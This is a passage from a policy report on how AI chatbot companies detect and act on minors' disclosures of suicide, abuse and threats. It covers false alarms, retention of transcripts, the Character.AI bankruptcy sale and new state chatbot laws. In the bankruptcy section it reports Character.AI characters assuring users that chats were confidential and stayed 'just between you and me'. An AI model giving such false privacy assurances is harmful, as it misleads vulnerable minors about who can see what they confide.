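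The agencies then reached these outcomes for the children involved:

| Outcome | Share of children |
|---|---|
| The agency substantiated abuse or neglect, or found reason to suspect it | 15.8% |
| The agency investigated but did not substantiate the allegation | 56.2% |
| The family received an alternative response, usually an offer of services with no finding on abuse | 13.9% |
| Nobody had alleged abuse of this child, who was often the sibling of one who was named | 11.8% |
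| Other | 2.2% |

Excluding children for whom no finding was due, agencies substantiated abuse or neglect for about 22% of the children they investigated. This figure does not measure the precision of abuse reports, because reports about the other 78% were not necessarily false alarms.

#### Why "unsubstantiated" does not mean false

Suppose a teacher reports what the 14-year-old said about his stepfather. By the time a caseworker visits, the bruises have faded, the stepfather denies everything, and the boy, who has to go on living there, says he made it up. The caseworker may not have enough evidence to substantiate the report, even though the beatings happened.

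The outcome also depends on the state. New York recently raised its standard of proof from "some credible evidence" to a preponderance, meaning that the abuse more likely than not occurred. Texas narrowed its definition of neglect. In 2024, New Jersey recorded 1.2 victims for every 1,000 children and Maine recorded 15.4, a gap far too wide to reflect a real difference in how often parents hurt their children.

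According to Child Welfare Monitor, several studies that followed children after an investigation found that a report predicts later reports and developmental problems almost as well as a substantiated report does. If most unsubstantiated reports were mistaken, the children named in them should have done noticeably better than children with substantiated reports.

Child Welfare Monitor opposes recent efforts to scale back child protection. On the other side, the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR, 2026) points out that a "substantiated" report only means a caseworker thought the allegation was at least slightly more likely to be true than false. Both points are fair, and together they mean that we cannot tell from the official figures how many reports are correct.

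Finkelhor, Saito and Jones (2026) note that substantiated abuse has declined over time while reports have increased. This trend is just as hard to interpret, because abuse may have become rarer, agencies may have become stricter about evidence, or people may have begun reporting weaker cases.

#### Who the investigations reach

A child maltreatment investigation can frighten a family even if it finds nothing, and some groups face many more investigations than others. Kim, Wildeman and colleagues (2017), in *Lifetime Prevalence of Investigating Child Maltreatment Among US Children*, estimated that 37% of all American children and 53% of Black children experience an investigation by age 18.

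Substantiated cases show a similar pattern. The Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025) reports 7.4 victims per 1,000 children overall, 11.9 per 1,000 Black children, and 13.8 per 1,000 American Indian or Alaska Native children. Critics attribute part of the gap to biased reporting and to people mistaking poverty for neglect. Neglect accounts for about 65% of cases, according to CWLA's *The Nation's Children* (2026). Bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Black children also died from abuse or neglect at 3.1 times the rate of white children, and deaths are harder to over-report than neglect.

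A chatbot company might not know a user's race, which could remove one source of bias. But its classifier might misread dialect or slang more often for some groups than others, and the company would need data on its users' backgrounds to find out.

#### What happened when states widened their laws

Pennsylvania greatly expanded its reporting law after the Penn State scandal, in which a football coach had sexually abused boys for years. The new rules took effect at the end of 2014. The state's Department of Human Services recorded about 29,300 reports of suspected abuse in 2014 and 40,600 in 2015, while substantiated reports rose from about 3,300 to 4,200. Substantiated reports therefore rose by about 900 while total reports rose by about 11,300, a ratio of roughly 8%, compared with a substantiation rate of roughly 11% before the change.

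A lower threshold would be expected to have this effect. The state confirmed abuse in several hundred more cases, but the number of unconfirmed reports per confirmed case also rose. The comparison is imperfect because Pennsylvania broadened its definition of abuse at the same time, and the scandal had made people more alert.

*Universal Mandatory Reporting Policies and the Odds of Identifying Child Physical Abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) compared states that required everyone to report abuse with states that required only certain professions to do so. The states that required everyone to report did not have a higher rate of confirmed physical abuse, and a given report was less likely to be confirmed. The two groups of states may have differed in other ways, but the study gives little support to the idea that requiring more people to report uncovers more abuse.

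Texas and Arkansas, by contrast, have banned anonymous reports. In the following year, referrals fell by about 6% in Texas and 10% in Arkansas. Supporters of the bans say that anonymous reports are often frivolous, while Child Welfare Monitor cites research that such reports have saved children's lives. The declines can't settle this disagreement, because nobody knows how many of the reports that people didn't make would have identified real abuse or neglect.

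Reports from chatbot companies could add substantially to the agencies' work. If ten million teenagers used chatbots and abuse alarms had the same error rate as the reviewed suicide alerts in the earlier example, companies would send about 260,000 false reports a year, equal to 6% of current referrals. Agencies would have to read each one, though they would screen out many for lack of a name or address.

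### How an alarm can harm the child

A false alarm can hurt a child who was never in danger, but even a correct alarm can harm the child it is meant to protect. The worst outcomes usually come from telling the wrong person.

#### Police at the door

A night-time police visit may frighten and humiliate a teenager who has written a dark poem, and the neighbours may see it. As with emergency dispatches from crisis lines, the officers may know nothing about the person except that somebody reported a danger. If they expect the teenager to be violent, the visit itself could be dangerous.

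A correction the next day would not have undone the harm to the Tennessee girl. She didn't know why her parents hadn't come to the jail, and later told her mother she had thought they hated her. Her mother said in 2025 that the girl was doing better but was still terrified of meeting the school officers who had arrested her.

#### Exposing a secret to a hostile parent

An alert about suicide can lead a parent to discover something else their child has kept private. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that a Gaggle alert about self-harm had revealed a pupil's LGBTQ+ identity to an unsupportive family. Most staff said in surveys that the software was helpful, but the board voted in 2023 to stop using it, partly because of the risk of outing pupils. In Vancouver, alerts may have revealed the sexuality or gender identity of at least six pupils to school staff.

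OpenAI leaves the contents of the chat out of its alerts to parents, which lowers this risk. But a worried father will ask his daughter what is wrong, and he may search her phone if she won't answer. If she wrote that she wanted to die because she was pregnant and her parents would throw her out, the alert could lead them to find out and do so. A reviewer who had read the whole conversation could foresee this, but software that scored only her statement about dying could not.

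#### Retaliation

An abuser who learns that a child has told someone may punish the child for it. The 14-year-old's stepfather could do this after a parent alert, or after a caseworker visits, finds too little evidence and leaves. He might also take the boy's phone and stop him from seeing the friends or relatives he could have told next.

Federal statistics do not include such punishments, so their frequency is unclear. Some evidence comes from a survey of adults, *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues, 2020), which covered about 2,500 survivors of domestic abuse who had contacted a national hotline. Most of those who had been the subject of a professional's mandatory report said it had made their situation much worse. This result is only a rough guide to what would happen to a child, because survivors whose reports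 went well may have had less reason to contact a hotline, and adults can leave home more easily than children can.

### Does fear of being reported keep children quiet?

False alarms probably lead some teenagers to disclose less or avoid help. Many say they would do so if an adult might tell somebody, but there is less evidence on how many actually do.

The best experiment is nearly 30 years old. In *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care* (1997), Ford, Millstein and colleagues had 562 California high school students listen to a recording of a doctor's appointment. The recordings differed in what the doctor said about confidentiality. When the doctor offered some assurance of it, 46.5% of students were willing to disclose sensitive information about sex, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% when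 the doctor did not mention it.

The students' willingness to return to the doctor is more revealing:

| What the doctor said | Students willing to return |
|---|---|
| Everything would stay confidential | 72% |
| Most things would stay confidential, with some exceptions | 62% |
| Nothing about confidentiality | 53% |

Fewer students were willing to see a doctor who admitted there were exceptions to confidentiality than one who promised it absolutely, but more were willing to see that doctor than one who didn't mention it. A chatbot company could likewise tell teenagers in plain language what would trigger an alert and who would receive it. However, these students were only imagining an appointment, and it's unlikely that many were in serious danger at the time.

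The effect appears larger when the listener would tell a parent. For *Effect of Mandatory Parental Notification on Adolescent Girls' Use of Sexual Health Care Services* (2002), Reddy, Fleming and Swain asked 950 girls under 18 at family planning clinics in Wisconsin what they would do if the clinic had to tell their parents that they wanted prescription contraceptives. 59% said they would stop using at least some of the clinic's services or delay testing or treatment for sexually transmitted infections. These girls had already chosen a confidential clinic, so they probably had more to fear from their parents' reaction than other girls their age.

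More than a third of the abuse survivors in the study by Lippy and colleagues said they had avoided seeking help because of mandatory reporting. They were describing what they had done rather than predicting what they would do, although the respondents were adults.

Monitoring can silence children even when they have nothing dangerous to disclose. Zoe Reiland, a pupil in Owasso, told reporters that after learning about Gaggle she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. A counsellor in Vancouver found alerts useful for catching suicide and self-harm, but said that pupils who know about the alerts find ways around them.

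One bad experience can also discourage a whole class from confiding in adults. A teacher in Durham promised pupils that their assignment on mental health would be confidential, not knowing that the school was testing Gaggle. The software then alerted school officials to something private that one pupil had written. Classmates who heard about it had good reason to doubt any adult who later promised them confidentiality.

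Some teenagers who stop confiding in a chatbot might talk to a friend or a parent instead, which could be better for them, but others have nobody else to tell. If a 15-year-old types nothing because she fears an alert, she won't even see a hotline number, and the company will have no record that she needed help.

### Weighing a false alarm against a missed case

A simple rule follows from the arithmetic. If *p* is the precision, an alert does more good than harm on average when *p* × (the good a correct alert does) is greater than (1 − *p*) × (the harm a false one does). The lower the precision, the more good each correct alert must do:

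| Precision | Example | A correct alert must do at least |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | The invented classifier without human review | 7.4 times as much good as a false one does harm |
| About 35% | Gaggle's alerts in Lawrence | About twice as much |
| 71% | The invented classifier with human review | 0.4 times as much |

When a child's life is at stake, the benefit of a milder response easily exceeds 7.4 times the harm of a false alarm. An unneeded crisis referral irritates a safe teenager for a few seconds, so ChatGPT could show the crisis line number to nearly 10,000 teenagers who don't need it in order to reach 1,350 who do. A false alert to a kind and sensible parent might cause an hour of anxiety. A police referral needs much better evidence, because a false one can do lasting damage.

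But a correct alert does not always prevent a death. Most teenagers with suicidal thoughts survive without anybody sending one, and some parents will not know what to do when they receive one. The average alert therefore does much less good than saving a life, although nobody has measured how much less. The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests suggest that ChatGPT currently sends too few alerts rather than too many, which spares some families a false alarm but leaves others without a warning.

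The calculation also leaves out the children who stay silent. Suppose alerts reduced teenagers' willingness to disclose by about 16%, as the missing assurance did in the experiment by Ford and colleagues. About 240 of the 1,500 teenagers in danger would then write nothing. The reviewed system would reach about 1,020 of the others, but whether that justified discouraging the 240 would depend on how much better an alert is than a hotline number. The alerts are clearly worthwhile if an alert helps one teenager in ten and a hotline number helps one in a hundred, but not if the two help about equally often.

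Missing a disclosure of abuse does a different kind of harm. The Children's Bureau estimates that 2,000 children died from abuse or neglect in 2023, but 44% of them were under a year old, too young to confide in a chatbot. The 14-year-old is more likely to survive and go on being beaten for years. A report could end the beatings sooner, even if the first investigation finds too little evidence.

For him, who receives an alert matters more than how accurate it is. An alert to his stepfather would put him in more danger even if the classifier and the reviewer were both right. A teacher or a child abuse investigator could do him some good even if they were not sure his account was true.

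## What happens to the conversations that are stored?

A teacher can report the 14-year-old's account of his stepfather from memory, but a chatbot company has only its stored data. Child protective services would need to know what the boy wrote and when. Anyone who later asked whether the company should have acted sooner would have to rely on the same records.

A report needs much less information than a company may hold. A page of chat and a home address could be enough for a caseworker, while the company might have a year of a boy's conversations, most of them about homework or girls. As long as the company keeps those conversations, a court can demand them, a hacker can steal them, and the company can try to sell them if it goes bankrupt.

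### How a transcript compares with other records

| Record | What it usually contains | How long it lasts | Does a privilege protect it in court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist's file | Diagnosis, treatment and a summary of each session | In California, at least until a patient treated as a minor turns 25 | Usually, with exceptions such as child abuse |
| School file | Grades, attendance, discipline and perhaps a note about an incident | Depends on the state and the type of record | Rarely, though some states protect what pupils tell counsellors |
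| Crisis line log | The counsellor's notes or, on a text line, the whole conversation | Depends on the line | Depends on the state and the counsellor's training |
| Chatbot transcript | Every word on both sides, with times and account details | Depends on the company | No court appears to have recognised one |

In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for what patients tell their psychotherapists, reasoning that treatment depends on patients being able to speak freely. The privilege generally keeps a therapist's file out of a lawsuit. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that attorney–client privilege did not cover what a criminal defendant had typed to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, partly because Claude is not a lawyer. A court could use the same reasoning to deny psychotherapist privilege to conversations with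 ChatGPT, since ChatGPT is not a therapist.

Text-based crisis lines also store the exact words of each conversation, but they have a slightly stronger legal case for keeping them confidential. In 2001, a federal appeals court extended the therapist's privilege to unlicensed counsellors in an employee assistance programme, and a crisis line could argue that its trained volunteers do similar work.

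A transcript reveals much more about a child than a therapist's notes do. A therapist who writes "suicidal thoughts with a plan, mother informed" records the danger but leaves out most of the session. A transcript of a 15-year-old's conversation includes her plan along with what she wrote about her friends, her body and her parents' marriage.

### What companies keep and delete

The table gives rules that four companies published in 2025. They may have changed some of them since.

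| Company and chatbot | Chats the user leaves in place | Chats the user deletes | What can outlast deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | No fixed limit | Deleted from its systems within 30 days | Chats it needs for security or legal reasons, and chats it has already separated from the account |
| Google (Gemini) | 18 months by default, if the user saves activity | Removed from the account | Chats chosen for human review, for up to three years, without a link to the account |
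| xAI (Grok) | No fixed limit | Deleted within 30 days | Chats it needs for safety or legal reasons |
| Anthropic (Claude, adults only) | Up to five years for training, if the user agrees | Deleted within 30 days | Chats flagged as breaking its rules, for up to two years, and their safety scores, for up to seven |

Google left activity saving off by default for users under 18, but not for adults. With saving off, it kept chats for no more than 72 hours. This protects a teenager's privacy well, but if the 14-year-old described a beating on Thursday evening, the chat might be gone when a caseworker asked for it on Monday. In ChatGPT, a linked parent can stop OpenAI from training its models on a teenager's chats, but this doesn't set a date for deleting them.

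The companies' exceptions to deletion matter most after a minor's disclosure. OpenAI's exception is broad enough to cover a chat that reviewers flagged for violence, but its published rule gave no limit on how long such chats could be kept. A teenager who deletes one therefore can't tell whether OpenAI still has it.

Anthropic set clearer limits, but they apply to chats that break its rules. A threat like the 16-year-old's would break them, but a suicidal message is usually a plea for help. Anthropic could therefore keep his messages for two years, while the 15-year-old's could be erased within a month of her deleting them. It could keep the safety score for five years longer than the messages. The score might then show that the software had flagged something, but nobody could check whether it had been right.

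### Laws and court orders that prevent deletion

A company that reports one of the listed sexual crimes against children to the CyberTipline must preserve the contents of the report for a year. Until 2024 the period was 90 days, which often ran out before the police asked for the evidence. The company must also preserve other easily accessible files that could help explain the report, and it may keep the material longer to help reduce online child sexual exploitation.

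No similar federal rule covers the beating, the suicide plan or the threat. Under the Stored Communications Act, police who already know about a chat can require a company to keep it for 90 days while they seek a warrant, and can renew the request once, but the Act may not cover chatbots. A request also can't recover a chat that the company deleted before the police heard of it.

#### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

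A lawsuit that has nothing to do with children can also suspend a company's deletion rules. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and worried that users were deleting chats that could serve as evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered free accounts and ordinary paid ones, but not those of large businesses and universities. The court rejected OpenAI's objection that the order broke its privacy promises to users.

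The order therefore applied to a teenager who told ChatGPT something in June 2025, regretted it and deleted the chat. OpenAI would have kept the chat because newspapers wanted to know whether other people had used ChatGPT to read their articles.

OpenAI's obligation to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the judge approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved, and said only a small, audited legal and security team could access them. In a separate dispute, the court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million older conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that order in January 2026.

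The order may have had the unplanned benefit of preserving conversations that British Columbia later asked to see. It was in force when OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account in June 2025, so OpenAI could not have deleted that account's conversations, even if its ordinary rules would have required it.

### The federal children's privacy rule

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) protects children under 13, so it doesn't cover any of the three teenagers. It applies to online services aimed at children and to any service whose operator actually knows a user is under 13. The operator generally needs a parent's verified consent before collecting the child's personal information.

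The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A company may now keep a child's information only as long as is reasonably necessary for the purpose it was collected for, and never indefinitely. It must publish a written retention policy. It also needs separate parental consent before disclosing the information to third parties, unless the service can't work without the disclosure. The FTC does not consider disclosure for training AI models necessary to a service.

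These rules are good for a child with trustworthy parents but work badly for a 12-year-old who types her age into ChatGPT and then writes that her father hurts her. Once the company knows her age, it must get a parent's consent or delete what it has collected. Her parents also have a right to review the information collected from her, which would probably include a transcript linked to her account. The rule lets a company use a child's name and contact details without consent to protect her safety, or to inform the police where other law permits, but it does not specify what the company should do when the parent is the danger.

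Some state laws also protect older children. Texas bars digital services from sharing or selling the identifying information of anyone under 18 without a parent's permission, according to the Texas Attorney General.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and asked to sell all or most of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed legal costs, difficulty becoming profitable and investors' fear of lawsuits, as KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reports. Disney's $20 million offer for a licence to some of the technology excluded users' data, so the app and the chats needed another buyer.

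The chats came from more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to registered minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). Users had told characters posing as therapists and doctors about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The company had linked each chat to a profile and an IP address. It was also selling the risk scores it had given flagged users, so a buyer could have picked out the teenagers who seemed most troubled.

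The true number of minors is probably higher than 2.1 million, because that figure includes only those who gave an age under 18. The states warned that the company may have classified many children's data as adult data (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*).

Character.AI should have deleted many of the minors' chats before the auction. Its ban on open-ended chats for under-18s was due to begin on 24 November 2025, according to a complaint by the Kentucky Attorney General, so any such chat from a registered minor was likely to be over a year old by the time of the auction. If the company had deleted these chats when it closed the feature, they could not have been put up for sale.

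#### The argument from the privacy policy

Bankruptcy law restricts a company's sale of personal information if its privacy policy prohibited transferring that information to outsiders on the day the company filed for bankruptcy. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), from the anoni.net community, explains that such a sale can go ahead only if it is consistent with the policy, or if an independent privacy ombudsman has advised the court and the judge has held a hearing. Character Technologies argued that it needed no ombudsman because its policy allowed the transfer.

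The wording gave the company a reasonable case. Even the August 2025 version allowed it to "disclose certain information" in a sale of its assets. But the company had also told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", and a teenager who read that would hardly have expected their information to be auctioned.

The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on 1 July 2026, while looking for a buyer, according to Smalley (2026) in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. When users asked a Character.AI chatbot whether their conversations were private, it called itself "a safe, confidential space". A therapist character tested by two consumer groups wrote that "anything you share here stays just between you and me", according to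 Jones (2026) in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*. A child is far more likely to have read these replies than a clause about business transfers.

Judge Brendan Shannon at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman. The court later ordered the appointment, and the US Trustee named Lucy Thomson on 18 November.

#### The opening bid and the states' objections

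On 14 November, Character Technologies chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed in Delaware the day before, to open the bidding for the app and its data at $10 million. The company asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's backer confidential, arguing that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The judge approved the bidder after the company identified the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

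The contract asked a great deal of the court. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, describes three of its terms:

- The court would have to let the chats move to the buyer without anyone's further consent.
- Character Technologies' promises about privacy, age checks and minors would expire when the sale closed.
- The buyer would have no liability for anything that had happened between users and the chatbots before then.

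Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected in late November, arguing that the buyer could ignore deletion requests, use the chats however it liked and resell them. They wanted the court to reject the terms or at least exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America had separately warned that advertising firms and data brokers could exploit the chats.

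#### The auction

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million.

The company announced the result in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) and made a large concession. The buyer would receive no accounts or data belonging to users under 18. The company denied that the deal was "a sale of user data to a data buyer", since the buyer would keep the app running and adult users would keep their chat histories. As of 5 December the judge had not approved the sale. He was due to hear the case on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sale around the end of the month.

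For children whose ages the company has right, the concession meets the states' main demand. It may not help minors who registered as adults, or young adults who confided in a chatbot as children. A girl who wrote about suicide at 16, in 2024, is 18 now, and the company may well treat her as an adult user whose whole history goes to the buyer. The states' objection would protect her because it covered chats that users "created when they were minors".

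It is also unclear who will keep the excluded chats. The announcement doesn't specify whether the bankrupt company will delete or store the minors' data, and families and state investigators may still need some of it as evidence.

The buyer is also getting the AI models. Character.AI has acknowledged training its models on users' conversations, and Jones points out that a model can retain personal details after the company deletes the original chats. In 2022 the FTC required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models built with data from children under 13. The attorneys general cited cases like this one and asked the judge to exclude models trained on sensitive data. That condition would be much more expensive than leaving out some accounts, because the app can't run without a model.

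### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Services staffed by people have also used disclosures commercially. In 2018, the charity Crisis Text Line set up a for-profit company, Loris, and gave it data from its conversations after removing names and other identifying details. Loris used what it learned to build software that helps customer service staff handle difficult conversations. The charity owned part of Loris and hoped the profits would help pay for its crisis work.

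Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, and many people were appalled. Crisis Text Line defended it by pointing out that its terms of service disclosed the sharing and that the data was anonymous, but within days it ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data. Loris said it had not used any of it since the beginning of 2020.

Crisis Text Line's defence was similar to Character Technologies' argument from its privacy policy, and is weak for the same reason. A 15-year-old who texts a crisis line at midnight will not read the terms first, and if she does, she may feel she has no choice but to accept them. Anonymity is a better answer, but a partial one. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Smalley, warns that intimate details can identify people even without their names. Someone who knew the 14-year-old might recognise him from his stepfather's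 job, his sister's age and the town's football team.

The charity at least shared its data with a company it had founded, for a purpose it had chosen, and could end the arrangement when people complained. A bankrupt company has much less freedom, because it has to raise as much money as it can from its assets to repay its creditors.

### Deleting early or keeping the evidence

Early deletion is the only sure protection against a sale, a leak or a court order, but it can also destroy evidence that would help the child. Suppose the 14-year-old retracts what he said about the beatings when a caseworker visits, then two years later tells a teacher about them. The original messages, with their dates, would strongly support him.

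Families who sue also need the records. Much of what the parents in the Raine and Garcia cases alleged came from transcripts, and without OpenAI's internal flags the Raines could not argue that its software had detected the danger. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to prefer a short retention period, and it can present that choice as respect for privacy. American courts expect a company to stop deleting relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a particular suit, but a company that never notices a minor's disclosure may not foresee a suit over it.

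A company could delete ordinary teenage chats after a month or so but keep flagged passages for a year, the period that already applies to CyberTipline reports. It could keep a short note for longer, recording when the software flagged the chat, whether a person read it and what that person decided. The note would help a court or regulator judge the company without exposing everything the teenager wrote. Flagged passages would be the most sensitive records, so the company would need to keep them separate from data it uses for training or could sell.

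This arrangement deletes unflagged chats first, including those in which the classifier missed a teenager in danger. An auditor who wanted to count these misses would have to read unflagged chats before they were deleted. In the earlier example with a million teenagers, the classifier missed 150 of the 1,500 in danger. To find ten of those 150 by random sampling, an auditor would have to read a week of chats from about 66,000 teenagers, nearly all of whom were fine. Reading only chats that scored just below the alarm threshold would greatly reduce that number, but it would overlook any teenager whose message the classifier had scored as harmless.

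The child's own wishes also matter. If the 14-year-old deletes a chat because his stepfather checks his phone, he needs it off the phone at once, but he might later be glad that a copy was kept. If he deletes it because he regrets telling anyone, he would probably want every copy gone. A company could ask whether he wants the chat removed only from his phone or deleted everywhere, as long as the question doesn't stay on the screen for his stepfather to find.

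## What do the new state chatbot laws require?

The main state chatbot laws mostly require a crisis referral when a user mentions suicide or self-harm. California's Adam's Law, most of which takes effect in July 2027, also requires companies to tell a parent in some cases. None of the laws appears to require a company to tell the police or child protective services about anything a child discloses.

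At least ten states have new chatbot laws. As of about May 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, listed nine in *SB 5 in Five*: California, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon and Washington. Colorado joined them on 29 May. The total depends on what counts as a chatbot law. Utah, for example, has regulated mental health chatbots since 2025 but is not on the list.

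### Eight laws in six states

California and New York have each passed two laws. The laws in the table that require a response to suicidal users cover users of all ages, except Adam's Law, which covers only minors.

| Law | In force | Chatbots covered | When the rules for minors apply | Danger the company must respond to | Outsiders it must tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Those capable of meeting a user's social needs | The company knows that the user is a minor | Suicide and self-harm | None |
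| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Mostly July 2027 | Same as SB 243 | Always, unless the company has determined that the user is an adult | Suicide and self-harm | A parent, in some cases |
| New York Article 47 | November 2025 | Those designed to simulate a relationship | It has no separate rules for minors | Suicide and self-harm | None |
| New York S9051-B | January 2027 | Almost any conversational chatbot | Always, unless an age check shows that the user is an adult | None | None |
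| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | Those able to sustain a relationship | The company knows that the user is a minor, or aims the chatbot at minors | Suicide and self-harm, including eating disorders | None |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | Those designed to simulate a relationship | The company knows or has reason to believe that the user is a minor | Suicide and self-harm | None |
| Colorado HB26-1263 | January 2027 | Public services that mainly simulate human conversation | The company knows that the user is a minor, and it must estimate every user's age | Suicide and self-harm | None |
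| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | January 2027 | AI companions | The user is a minor | Self-harm and other specified expressions | None |

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) gives the most detail on what a crisis referral must contain. The chatbot must give a suicidal user contact details and a link for 988. If the company identifies the user as under 25, the chatbot may offer an accredited youth helpline instead. The company must also use clinical best practices to decide what further help the chatbot gives someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the referral. Because the chatbot gives this help itself, the law does not require anyone at the company to read the conversation.

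Connecticut's governor signed its law on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026). Parts of it took effect in October, and Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) says the companion rules start in January 2027.

### How a company learns that a user is a minor

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) imposes extra duties towards minors only when a company "knows" that a user is one. Oregon's standard, "reason to believe", is easier to meet. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT kept treating users as adults after they typed that they were 13. A company whose chatbot did this could argue that it didn't know the users' age, but it would struggle to argue that it had no reason to believe they were minors.

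Adam's Law removes most of this argument, because a company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. In the paper *Adam's Law* (2026), the lawyers Eichen and Leong explain how this should work. Under a separate California law, the operating system on a phone or computer asks for the user's age at setup and passes an age bracket to each app. The law treats a company that receives the bracket as knowing it. For people who use a chatbot in a web browser, the company will need another method, such as estimating age from a photo of the user's face. California's attorney general has proposed rules under which a user's stated age would not be enough.

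New York's newer law has a similar rule. A company may rely on a user's stated age only if the user claims to be a minor. It must also offer at least one way to prove age that either doesn't require government identification or keeps the user anonymous.

These rules would make it harder for the 15-year-old to pass as an adult by entering a false birth year. But they would not link her account to a parent's, so a company could know her exact age and still have nobody to alert.

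California may briefly have fewer chatbot rules for minors than it has now. Adam's Law repeals SB 243's rules for users known to be minors, which include break reminders every three hours and measures against sexually explicit images. The repeal appears to take effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacement rules begin on 1 July. The duty to give crisis referrals continues throughout.

### When must a company tell a parent?

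Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, is the only one of these laws with a clear duty to tell a parent. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets out what a company must do as the danger to a child grows:

1. It must have a crisis protocol that includes a timely and clear referral to a service such as a suicide hotline.
2. If it determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must take at least one of two further steps. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, or it can give the child a streamlined way to connect directly to 988 or a similar helpline.
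3. If it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent if practicable. It must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

The choice in the second step makes the law much weaker than it first appears. When the 15-year-old writes that she will end her life tonight, the company can comply by giving her a button that calls 988. It doesn't have to tell anyone, even if she doesn't press the button. *A Victory for Children*, the summary from Senator Steve Padilla's office, lists "provisions requiring notice to a parent" when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm. A parent who read only that summary would expect an alert that the law doesn't guarantee.

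OpenAI's voluntary alerts therefore go further than the law will require. OpenAI could stop alerting parents about imminent danger in July 2027 and still comply, as long as it gave teenagers a direct connection to a crisis line. The duty begins only when the company "determines" that the threat is credible and imminent. The law sets no deadline for that decision and doesn't require a human reviewer to make it.

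An earlier draft covered more kinds of harm and did not require the threat to be imminent. According to California Legislature staff, it required notice to a linked parent within 12 hours of the account showing a substantial risk of harm. That would have done more for the girl, but 12 hours would still have been too slow because she wrote "tonight".

#### After a child has been harmed

After serious self-harm, a company can't refer the child to a helpline instead of notifying a parent, and the duty to notify applies even if the child's account isn't linked to a parent's. If a girl writes that she hurt herself badly last week, the company may have to look for a parent's contact details, perhaps in its billing records. The company could argue that this wasn't practicable, a term the law does not define.

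It's also unclear what counts as knowing. The duty applies if a company "knows" of the death or injury "based on the child user's conversations". A court could decide that a company knows what its classifier has flagged, or only what an employee has read. The second interpretation would again reward companies for having employees read fewer conversations.

#### When the parent is the danger

Adam's Law, unlike OpenAI's published process, accounts for the risk that alerting a parent could endanger the child. Before any harm has happened, the company must notify a linked parent only "if that notification does not risk a threat of serious harm" to the child. If the 14-year-old wrote that his stepfather beats him and that he wants to die, the company could connect him to 988 instead of sending an alert. A classifier that detected only suicide risk would not be enough, because the company would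 also need to notice the abuse.

The law also requires the company to tell a child with a linked account, in suitable language, that it may notify a parent, and to tell the child if it does. A child who knows this in advance can decide what to write, much as a patient can decide what to say after a therapist explains the limits of confidentiality.

The duty that follows actual self-harm has no such exception. It requires notice to "a parent", so the company could contact the boy's mother instead of his stepfather. A stepfather who has not adopted the boy or become his guardian would usually not meet the law's definition of a parent, although the company might not know his legal status. If the boy's only parent were the abuser, the company would have to argue that notifying that parent wasn't practicable.

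An abusive parent could also try to use California's general privacy law to see the preserved conversations. The chatbot law does not change a parent's right under that law to request a child's personal information, and the company may not delete the boy's account while it holds the conversations.

### Abuse at home and threats to others

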